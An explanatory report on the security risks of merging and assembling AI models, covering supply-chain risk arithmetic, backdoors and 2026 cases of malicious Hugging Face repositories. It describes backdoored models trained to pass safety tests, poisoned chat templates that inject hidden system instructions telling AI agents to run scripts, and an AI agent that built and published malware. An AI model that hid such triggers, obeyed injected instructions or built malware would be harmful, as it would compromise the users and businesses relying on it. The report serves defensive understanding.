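# Security risks of merging several AI models into one application

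## What does it mean to merge several models into one application?

Model merging, in the broad sense, means building one application out of several machine-learning models that other people have already trained. A business may combine the models into a single new one or keep them separate and have them pass data to one another. Both approaches save most of the cost of training, but they also bring files from several publishers into the business's software, and an attacker needs to control only one of those files. Every outside file adds to the application's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could influence or enter it.

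### Weights, base models and the files around them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments to each one until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are right often enough. A mid-sized language model has several billion weights, and they determine what the model does, so the same network with different weights is a different model.

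Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start with a base model that a large developer has already trained on a broad body of text or images. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and weight merging depends on the changes being small.

A fine-tuned model takes up as much disk space as its base. An adapter takes up less because it stores only a small set of extra weights that change the base model's behaviour. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widespread kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The trainer leaves a table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The adapted weights are W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows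 and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 together hold 64,000. A user can load the adapter alongside the base model or permanently add sBA to W, which leaves no separate adapter to inspect.

Language models compute with numbers, so each one comes with a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and looks up a number for each piece in a table. The same table turns the model's output back into text. A developer who downloads "a model" therefore gets a package of files. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists the architecture (the layout of the network), the weights, vocabulary files and configuration settings among the package's contents. A component of an application is any model, adapter, tokenizer or accompanying file in it that someone else made.

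Most components come from model hubs, public sites where anyone can publish and download models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub, on 28 February 2026. They then excluded repositories less than 180 days old or smaller than 300 MiB. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Likes are a crude measure of attention, but outsiders have probably looked closely at few of the rest.

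Models on the hub are also built from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the records of 1.86 million models to draw their family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 documented descendants, in a tree five generations deep. A business that downloads a model from the bottom of such a tree relies on the work of everyone who built the models above it. The record of this descent is the model's lineage. Lineage is part of the model's provenance, which is the record of who made a component, what they made it from and what anyone has done to it since. Provenance records are often poor.

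### Three practices with one name

Merging can mean combining the weights of several models, assembling several models into one application, or having several parties build a model jointly. Each exposes a business to different risks.

Weight merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic into one new model, usually without further training. The arithmetic works on differences. Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, and what remains is the task vector, the change that fine-tuning made. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, a paper on attacks against merged models, give one formula that covers the common methods:

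merged weights = base weights + the sum of (merging coefficient × task vector)

The merging coefficient is the number that multiplies a task vector before the vector is added to the sum. A toy model with two weights is enough to show the whole procedure.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned model B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
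| Task vector of A | +0.4 | 0 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | −1.0 |
| Merged model, coefficient 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The first merged weight is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the second is 2.0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = 1.5. With two models and a coefficient of one half, the result is always the plain average of A and B. A coefficient of 1 would keep both changes at full strength and give (1.4, 1.0). That would be better if each task used separate weights, but in real models the task vectors overlap and interfere. Zhang and colleagues give 0.3 as the standard coefficient for models from different domains, regardless of how many are merged. For N models from the same domain, they give 1/N, which produces the plain average.

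Interference is worst where two models change the same weight in opposite directions and the changes cancel. According to Liu and colleagues, TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, picks the dominant direction for each weight across the models, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE, short for "Drop And REscale" in *Merge and Conquer* (2026), sets a random share of each task vector to zero and enlarges the rest. According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), this keeps the spread of the model's outputs the same.

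Merging weights requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The units in a layer of a network can stand in any order without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained from scratch have their units in unrelated orders, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from one base keep the base's order. Their weights also stay close together, which limits how much averaging can increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained models, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L bounds how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance between the models therefore reduces this bound to a quarter.

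Models that share a common base can still merge badly if they have since drifted apart. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) took a general language model with seven billion weights and trained separate versions for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. The starting model averaged 31.3 across seven test categories, and a model made by averaging the specialised versions' weights scored 36.9. When the training also included a large amount of additional text from some of the specialist fields, the merged model scored 6.5, far below the starting model.

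In an assembled application, several models stay separate and pass data to one another, with no arithmetic on their weights. One model's output may become another's input, or one model may score or correct what another has produced. The models do not need to share a base model, architecture or type of data. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 61 language models from academic researchers and tried 14 ways of combining them. Some methods sent each question to the most suitable model, and others fed the models' answers back to the group for revision. These methods used the original models unchanged. To merge weights, the researchers first had to train a set of stand-ins that all had the same architecture, each imitating one contributed model.

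In a jointly built model, several parties each train part of one network. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model for organisations that hold data they may not share, such as hospitals and financial firms. Each layer of the network contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Each data owner receives the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private data. The owner then hands over the expert and a matching entry for the router, but keeps the data. Because every expert is trained against the same frozen model, the experts work together without any joint training. Federated learning, an older approach to the same problem, requires all participants to send updates to a single shared model in synchronised rounds, which takes substantial resources. Morrison and colleagues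 combined their four specialised versions into a model with experts and a small trained router, and this model scored 49.1 on the tests where averaging had scored 36.9.

Security depends heavily on where each model's contribution is stored. In an assembled application, every model keeps its own files, so the business can remove one. FlexOlmo allows the same with an expert. A weight merge combines all the contributions into one set of numbers, and removing one means subtracting its task vector or redoing the merge without it. Both methods require files that the business may no longer have. These practices can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues consider several companies that each fine-tune a model on private data and then pool the results by weight merging, and an assembled application can include a weight-merged model.

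### Why businesses do it, and how often

Users can merge model weights on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and without the custom code and delicate tuning that fine-tuning requires, according to Crisostomi's doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026). They also don't need the models' training data, which they often could not get. The merged model takes no more computing power to run than one of the original models, and it combines their skills. For example, merging a model that can program with one that can speak Japanese produces a model that can program in Japanese.

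Crisostomi notes that companies often average several fine-tuning runs of one base model on the same task to get the best possible version, while people in the open-source community mostly merge models that others have fine-tuned for different tasks. This difference matters for security because a company that averages its own runs depends on no outsider except the maker of the base model, whereas one that merges models from a hub may depend on another publisher for each model it adds.

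The benefit of merging models published by strangers is less clear. Liu and colleagues gathered 958 adapters that users had published for one of Meta's Llama models and merged selections of them, with tuned coefficients, for 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task. The merges could beat the base model, but they brought no consistent gain over a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When the researchers added that new adapter to the merge, performance was about the same whether the other adapters were the published ones or random numbers. Adapters that the researchers trained for closely related tasks did help. Still, a business that merges whatever adapters it finds on a hub may be taking on outside components for a benefit it could get by training its own adapter on a hundred examples.

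The case for assembled applications is stronger, since a model that recognises handwriting and a model that drafts letters cannot replace each other. An engineer who looks only at accuracy also has some reason to keep adding models. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, scores rose by 28.78% on average as the pool grew from 2 models to 32, although methods that only routed each question to one model gained little from a bigger pool and sometimes got worse.

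The available figures on how often applications combine models come from open-source software, and companies' internal systems may differ. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) found that 1,209 of 2,928 machine-learning systems on GitHub (41%) loaded pre-trained models from a hub. They also examined 26 end-user applications by hand. Half used more than five models, including ones the developers had built themselves, and one chatbot used 18. Three applications let users choose any model from a hub, so the number of possible components had no fixed limit.

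Yasmin and colleagues then examined 401 GitHub projects that rely on pre-trained models for their core function, using the code as it stood in February 2024. More than half of the projects, 208, used more than one model. In 149 projects, the models were interchangeable: several could do the same job, and the user or the program picked one. In 92, they were complementary, each with its own job. Some projects had both arrangements. Only the projects with complementary models, 23% of the total, are clearly assembled applications. Interchangeable models are still part of the attack surface, because somebody may select them.

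Weight merges are harder to count. Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer on Hugging Face than the other ways of deriving one model from another, but Crisostomi puts them at roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. People who compete for a place in a ranking probably merge far more often than ordinary publishers do. If so, merges are over-represented in a list that a business might consult to find a good model.

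### An insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an insurer builds software to help its staff answer claims. The software combines seven outside components, counting each download and its accompanying files as one.

| Component | Its job | What the insurer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Form reader | Turns scanned claim forms into text | Runs it separately |
| Embedding model | Turns text into lists of numbers, for search | Runs it separately |
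| Moderation model | Flags abusive or forbidden content | Runs it separately |
| Base language model | Supplies general command of language | Uses it as the base of the merge |
| First fine-tuned model | Adds knowledge of insurance | Merges its weights |
| Second fine-tuned model | Adds skill at summarising long files | Merges its weights |
| Adapter | Adds the tone of a business letter | Folds it into the merged weights |

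A customer sends a scanned accident form with a question. The form reader turns the scan into text, and the moderation model checks it. The embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program can find the policy clauses relevant to the claim. The language model then receives the form, the question and the clauses, and drafts a reply for a staff member to approve.

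The assistant is an application assembled from four running models. One of them, the language model, is itself a weight merge. Its weights are the sum of the base weights, half of each fine-tuned model's task vector, and the adapter's sBA. On the insurer's disk it looks like any other single model, although up to four publishers contributed to it.

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

Much of the research on attacking such systems concerns backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. An attacker can create one by adding doctored examples to a model's training data or by altering the training process. For image models, Zhang and colleagues describe the trigger as a small pattern at a fixed place in the picture. The model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture with the pattern to a category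 the attacker has chosen. In one of their illustrations, a model that recognises road signs classifies a 120 km/h speed-limit sign as a stop sign when the trigger is on it.

In the claims assistant, a backdoored form reader might transcribe every form correctly except those with a certain mark in the margin, where it would output a larger sum than the customer wrote. Ordinary testing would not find this, since no test form carries the mark. When several models are merged into a single model, that model can also inherit a backdoor from just one of them.

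Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. If 1,000 forms carry the mark and the reader inflates the sum on 930 of them, the rate is 93%. Interpreting this rate requires two other figures. One is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because nobody would adopt a form reader that fails on normal forms, however reliable its backdoor. The other is how often a model without a backdoor gives the same result, since a poor form reader will sometimes err in the customer's favour.

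## How much risk does each added model bring?

The insurer's claims assistant has seven outside components, and a backdoor in one of them, the form reader, is one way into it. People who warn that each added model "multiplies" cyber-risk could mean that seven components carry about seven times the risk of one, or that each new component multiplies the existing risk. If one component carried a 1% risk and each addition doubled it, seven would carry a 64% risk. The arithmetic supports the sevenfold figure, but only when the components fail for unrelated reasons.

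### What one component adds

Each added model brings risks beyond those in its weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code, altered tokenizers and vulnerable software dependencies among the dangers of packaging and distribution. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, adds risks from publishers' accounts, licences and unmaintained models in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, the third entry in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models.

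| What the business takes on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Weights | They may contain a backdoor or bias that nobody can see by reading the numbers |
| Configuration | Altered settings can change how the program builds the network, or start code during loading |
| Tokenizer | An altered table can turn words into the wrong numbers, or the model's output into different text |
| Loading code | It runs on the business's own computers, with the permissions the business gives it |
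| Publisher's account | A thief with the password can replace the files under a trusted name |
| Update channel | A new version can be worse than the one the business tested |
| Licence | Its terms may forbid what the business is doing with the model |

The weights are the hardest of these to check. A reviewer can read source code line by line, but OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and says that inspecting the file gives little assurance. Test scores don't give much more. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to do well on insurance questions and removes its main safety features. The attacker also trains it to score highly on safety tests while keeping narrow triggers, then publishes it on a hub, where people trust the scores. The insurer's first fine-tuned model, which adds knowledge of insurance, could be a model like this.

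The publisher's account and the update channel remain a risk after the download. A business that accepts every update automatically depends on the publisher keeping its account password secret. If it never updates, it avoids that danger but keeps every flaw the publisher later fixes. The licence also belongs in the inventory, even though it gives an attacker no way in, because a breach of its terms can force a business to withdraw a model, and a merged model may carry the licence conditions of every model that went into it.

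The insurer has fewer than 49 things to watch across its seven components, even though each has seven entries, because some entries overlap. The adapter normally uses the base model's tokenizer, two models from one publisher share an account, and a single program may load everything. This overlap leaves less to check, but it also lets one failure affect several components at once.

### The arithmetic for seven components

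Suppose that an attacker controls any given component with probability p, and that what happens to one component has no bearing on the others. Each component is then sound with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the attacker controls at least one is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% for the claims assistant, which has seven components, the chance is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 6.8%. The 1% is illustrative, not measured.

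| Components | Chance that the attacker controls at least one | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 6 | 11 |
| 7 | 6.8% | 21 | 120 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 28 | 247 |
| 18 | 16.5% | 153 | 262,125 |

If each component has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, each one adds almost the same risk. The first adds 1 percentage point and the seventh adds 0.94. The total for seven components is 6.79% rather than 7% because simple addition counts the cases with two compromised components twice. There are 21 pairs, each with a 0.01% chance that both are compromised, which accounts for the 0.21-point difference. The added risk shrinks faster when each component is more likely to be compromised. At 20% each, the first component adds 20 points and the seventh only about 5. Under these assumptions, the chance of a compromise never grows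 faster than the number of components. If the 1% is an annual chance and each year brings a fresh risk, the total for the same seven components reaches 19% over three years.

There is no good estimate of p. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) draws on 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026. The database's scans had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so the flagged share is very roughly 1%, which is close to the illustrative figure only by coincidence. A flag means that a file has a dangerous feature, and in many cases no attacker put it there. The database's categories cover code hidden in files and changes to a network's architecture, so it would probably miss a backdoor trained into the weights.

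The value of p also differs between components, so where a component comes from can matter much more than how many there are. Suppose six of the insurer's seven components come from careful publishers and have a p of 0.1% each, while the adapter comes from an unknown account and has a p of 5%. The total risk is 5.6%, nearly all of it from the adapter. If the insurer trained its own adapter, the risk from outside components would fall to 0.6%, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the application might lose little performance.

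A more basic objection is that the formula treats a compromise like an accident, whereas attackers choose their targets. Someone who wanted to break into this insurer's application would look at all seven components and work on the weakest. Against that attacker, an eighth component can add much risk only if it is less well protected than the weakest of the seven.

The number of possible combinations multiplies as components are added. Seven components form 21 pairs and 2^7 − 7 − 1 = 120 groups of two or more, and an eighth more than doubles the number of groups. A tester might need to examine each group, though most may be harmless. Only four of the insurer's components go into the weight merge, and they form 6 pairs and 11 groups. These counts matter chiefly because some models that are safe alone can become unsafe once merged, and a business that tests each model separately would miss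 the problem. Attacks that require control of two components are otherwise unlikely. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling each of the seven components, the chance of controlling two or more is only 0.2%, although it is much higher if one attacker published both.

### When one cause reaches several components

Real components are rarely independent. They may descend from the same base model, come from the same publisher or hub, or use the same software library. If all seven components could only be compromised together, by a single cause with a probability of 1%, the chance of any compromise would be 1% instead of 6.8%, but the damage would be much wider because it would affect the whole application.

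Most applications probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared cause compromises all seven components, and each component has a further 0.5% chance of being compromised by a cause of its own.

| Causes of compromise | Chance of at least one | Chance of all seven | Average number compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 6.8% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.07 |
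| Half shared, half separate | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| All shared | 1% | 1% | 0.07 |

The average number of compromised components is the same in every row, but when compromises share a cause, incidents are fewer and each affects more components. However the compromises are related, the chance of at least one is between 1%, the chance for a single component, and 7%, the sum of the individual chances. The 6.8% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the highest possible likelihood, but that assumption can greatly understate the damage from a single incident.

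Models normally need a common base for their weights to be merged, so a shared source of flaws is almost unavoidable. If the base in the claims assistant contains a backdoor, both fine-tuned models may contain it too, but the insurer would have inherited it from the base even without them. A flaw in the base weights enters the merge only once, however many models share it, so the two fine-tuned models don't make an attack through it more likely. They add only the risk from changes their own publishers made to the weights afterwards.

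Nguyen and colleagues traced the spread of a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, which the database had flagged because its file format can run code on loading. They found references to it in 449 code repositories, and 82 applications on Hugging Face used it. Developers had also fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which kept the unsafe format. A business could pick several of these fine-tuned models, believing that it was spreading its risk across publishers. However, a dangerous file poses little practical risk if no one loads it, and the researchers could find only 22.1% of all the flagged models in any open-source project.

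The shared cause can also be the software that connects an application to its models. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public site for Python packages, on 24 March 2026 and stayed up for about 40 minutes. An attacker had uploaded them directly, apparently through a maintainer's account. LiteLLM believes the trouble began with a security scanning tool used in its release process. The malicious versions seem to have been built to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and send them to the attacker.

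Some businesses received these versions without choosing LiteLLM, because another package they used had automatically installed the latest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it specified the exact version of each dependency. No one had tampered with a model's weights. An application that called seven models through the library was as exposed as one that called a single model.

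### What a compromised component can reach

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. They point out that the same text can be harmless when given to an isolated chatbot but dangerous when given to an AI agent that can write to a database. The impact of a compromise depends on the data a component can read and the actions the application lets it take.

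A staff member approves every reply from the claims assistant. If a backdoor made the form reader inflate the sum on marked forms, that person might notice by comparing the transcript with the scan. If the insurer let the assistant pay small claims by itself, the same backdoor would be equally likely but would move money directly.

A component with a small job can still do serious damage if it is compromised. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes an attacker taking over a filter, the part of an application that screens what goes in and out. The attacker could switch off the checks for chosen users or questions while the system looked normal to anyone monitoring it. The insurer's moderation model is such a filter. Adding it can lower risk, but its position also makes it valuable to an attacker. The paper also warns that a poisoned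 embedding model could fetch wrong or harmful information for particular questions. In the claims assistant, that might mean a reply based on the wrong policy clause.

The consequences of a compromise can affect the expected loss more than the number of components does. Suppose an application has seven components, each with a 1% chance of being compromised. A compromise would cost the insurer £10,000 for each of the first six and £1 million for the seventh. The expected loss is 1% of £1.06 million, or £10,600, and £10,000 of that comes from the seventh component. An eighth component like the first six would add just £100. As long as the losses add up, the expected loss is the same whether the compromises are independent or share a cause. An insurer would still treat the two cases differently, because a shared cause could bring the entire £1.06 million loss at once.

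Broad permissions can make each added component much riskier than this. If all seven components run under one account on one server, and each can run code when it loads, then each can reach everything the account can. A compromise of any component might then cost £1 million. The expected loss rises to nearly £70,000, and the eighth component adds close to £10,000 instead of £100. The Coalition for Secure AI lists excessive access rights as a separate threat because they enlarge the "blast radius" of an incident. The warning that each model multiplies the risk is closest to true in an application with such broad permissions, because every added component makes a compromise more likely and any compromise could cause the largest possible loss.

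### How security bodies describe the problem

OWASP, the Coalition for Secure AI and a group at Oxford all describe this as a supply chain problem, meaning that the risk comes from components other people make, but they focus on different sources of it. OWASP's 2025 entry focuses on the models and adapters a business brings in. It warns that published models come with no strong assurances of where they came from, that a supplier's adapter can compromise a sound base model, and that attackers can use merged models to get around reviews.

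OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition, which draws on thousands of real incidents. Supply chain risk fell from third to fourth, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*. Excessive agency, the danger of giving an AI system more permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. This change fits the view that what a compromised system is allowed to do deserves at least as much attention as how the attacker got in, but it does not show that suppliers have become safer.

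The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. In its paper, the group stresses that the parts around a model have suppliers too. Each filter has its own dependencies and update schedule, and compromising one widely used library can affect thousands of AI applications at once. The group adds that having so many parties involved makes it hard to establish who is responsible when something fails.

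*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (March 2026) goes furthest towards treating the application as a whole. The report is by Plexal, a British company that runs innovation programmes, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. It divides the supply chain into five layers, from hardware to the user interface, and describes components that "together expand the attack surface". Risks can arise in a single element or in the interactions between elements, and they can cascade when people reuse a component without rechecking it. The report also identifies "grey zones", where control or accountability is unclear. Pre-trained models are one of these, because an organisation inherits their behaviour without fully understanding or controlling it.

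In the same report, 78% of workshop participants said they had limited or partial visibility of their organisations' supply chains. A business in that position may not know its own n, and p is even harder to know. But only 18 people, from 13 organisations, completed the survey before the workshop, so 78% corresponds to 14 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The respondents were people with an interest in AI security, from government and from companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems. Such organisations probably know more about their suppliers than an ordinary business does, so visibility elsewhere may be worse. However, specialists may also be quicker to notice and admit what they cannot see.

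## What can a model's files do before the model answers anything?

A downloaded model is a folder of files, and some of those files can act as programs. They can run as soon as an engineer loads the model, with the same access to passwords, documents and networks as the engineer's own software. An attacker who uses these files does not have to train anything or tamper with a model's answers. Several of the malicious "models" that researchers found in 2026 had no weights.

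Merging gives a business more files to load. To build the language model in the claims assistant, the insurer's merging tool has to open the base model, both fine-tuned models and the adapter. A malicious file among them can compromise the machine that does the merging when the tool opens it, even if the merged model is clean. The insurer's server then loads the merged model and the other three components every time the assistant starts.

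### Weights that run code

Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a standard way of saving data called pickle, which many publishers have used for weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. These instructions can call functions that start other programs, so opening the file can run code the publisher chose. Hugging Face warns about this in its documentation, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, which also describes two malicious pickle models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the hub in 2025. Rapid7, another security company, has found attackers using pickle files there to deliver remote access trojans, which let an outsider control the victim's computer.

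A malicious file can be passed off as a model while containing very little of one. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a March 2026 case in which a repository was presented as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It held a 10.2 KB pickle file, whereas a language model's weights usually take up gigabytes. The file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands on it. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet run.

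Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running neural networks, default to a restricted mode that loads weights and blocks other instructions. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let a specially made file run code even with the restriction on.

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers. A program loads the file by copying the numbers into memory, without executing anything from it.

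### Python code that comes with the model

Some attackers put a program in the model's folder and ask the user to run it. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a Python file that downloaded password-stealing software for Windows. Hugging Face showed more than 200,000 downloads before it removed the repository.

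Running a publisher's code is sometimes legitimate. If a model has a new architecture, the standard software may not be able to build the network, so the publisher supplies Python code that can. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied settings like this on several model-sharing platforms in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, and called running publishers' code a critical security concern.

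If a user allows custom code, a model's files can run it before any weights load. An attacker exploited that setting in a campaign that began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign.

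The hub's scanners missed these repositories because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the Python code was neither. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts after Pluto Security complained, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version could break out of its container, the sealed-off part of a server where a program is supposed to stay.

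In November, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing malware on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent was a hacking tool called ARTEX that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On 24 November it published a fake version of a small Llama model containing custom code and two pickle files that would steal passwords and access keys. The agent also tried the model on its own machine, and fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware stole the agent's keys and posted them to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights and triggered no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

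In all these cases a careful user could have refused to run the code, but a flaw in Transformers removed that choice. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how the library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including those meant only for internal use. One of these internal settings could name a package on the hub with faster code for part of the network's computation. The library then downloaded and ran the package without asking, even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. An attacker could therefore run their own code on a user's machine just by naming their package in a model's configuration file.

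The flaw existed for 187 days, from 29 August 2025 until 4 March 2026. Users downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in that period, but this figure greatly overstates the danger. The attack worked only on computers that also had an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security replies that computers with `kernels` were often the most valuable targets, such as company servers with graphics processors and cloud passwords. It gives no example of an attacker using the flaw.

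Hugging Face fixed the flaw ten days after Pluto Security reported it. Most users had little reason to update quickly, because the release notes mentioned a security problem in one line, without a severity rating. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, but it did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads around then.

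Then in July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. These also let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Counting the PyTorch flaw, protective settings in three major libraries have failed since April 2025. Pluto Security's advice is to treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings, which seems right given these failures.

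### Chat templates and data after the weights

A language model reads one continuous piece of text, so before every reply a small program supplied with the model, called the chat template, converts the conversation into that form. The template marks who wrote what and can add standing instructions. GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers, stores the template and the weights in the same file.

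Most software runs the template in a restricted environment where it cannot start other programs, although JFrog's case included a template that tried to escape. An attacker can do harm without escaping, by using the template to add text that the model reads but the user never sees. In the claims assistant, this text might tell the model to replace the telephone number in every letter. The weights would be unchanged, and a record of what staff typed would look normal.

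Düzgün (2026) reports that Malspark, a security research project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for such templates on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, published by two accounts. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The title, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, overstates the finding, since one person can download a model several times.

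Three of the models targeted AI agents that have permission to run commands. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), when a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. To a user, this would look like a backdoor triggered by a very common phrase. Unlike a backdoor trained into the weights, it would disappear if the user replaced the template.

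The other two models carried a remote access trojan, stored after the last of the weights. A GGUF file lists where each table of weights begins and ends, and the programs that run these files ignore anything beyond that, so the trojan could be stored there without affecting the model. It could not start by itself. The attacker uploaded the models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on the 26th. The new templates were meant to make the models begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if a user pasted it into Windows. The trojan could steal browser passwords, log keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

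Because of the delay, a single check could miss the harmful version. A reviewer who read those templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, and a business that accepted updates automatically would have received the harmful version the next day. Some of the 1,946 downloads of these two models came before the change, so those users had the trojan on disk but no instruction to start it. Antivirus software raised no alert on either file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 28 November, although a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

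Researchers had already shown that poisoned templates work. Fogel and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Düzgün summarises, tried them on 18 models and four programs for running models. They also wrote instructions that stayed dormant until a certain phrase appeared, and they took over the actions of AI agents. Attackers' use of poisoned templates on a public hub in November was new.

A merging tool normally reads only the weights listed in each model's file and writes a new file, so data that an attacker appended to one of the originals will not reach the merged model. But the tool usually copies the chat template from one of the models, often the base, and a poisoned template in that model can pass into the merged model unchanged.

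### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors stops attacks that depend on the weights file itself. The format has no instructions to run, and it leaves no room for extra data because the loader rejects a file unless the listed tables of weights fill it exactly. A model normally comes with other files too, and the format has no effect on those.

| Route | When it takes effect | Does safetensors prevent it? |
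|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | When a program opens the weights | Yes |
| Data after the weights | When another program extracts it | Yes |
| Custom Python code | During loading, if the user allows it | No |
| Malicious configuration file | During loading, if the library has a flaw | No |
| Poisoned chat template | Before every reply | No |

Models with safetensors weights keep the template in a separate file, which an attacker can change just as easily. An attacker could have exploited the Transformers flaw through these models too, because the attack was in the configuration. A business that accepts only safetensors files has therefore dealt with two of the five routes.

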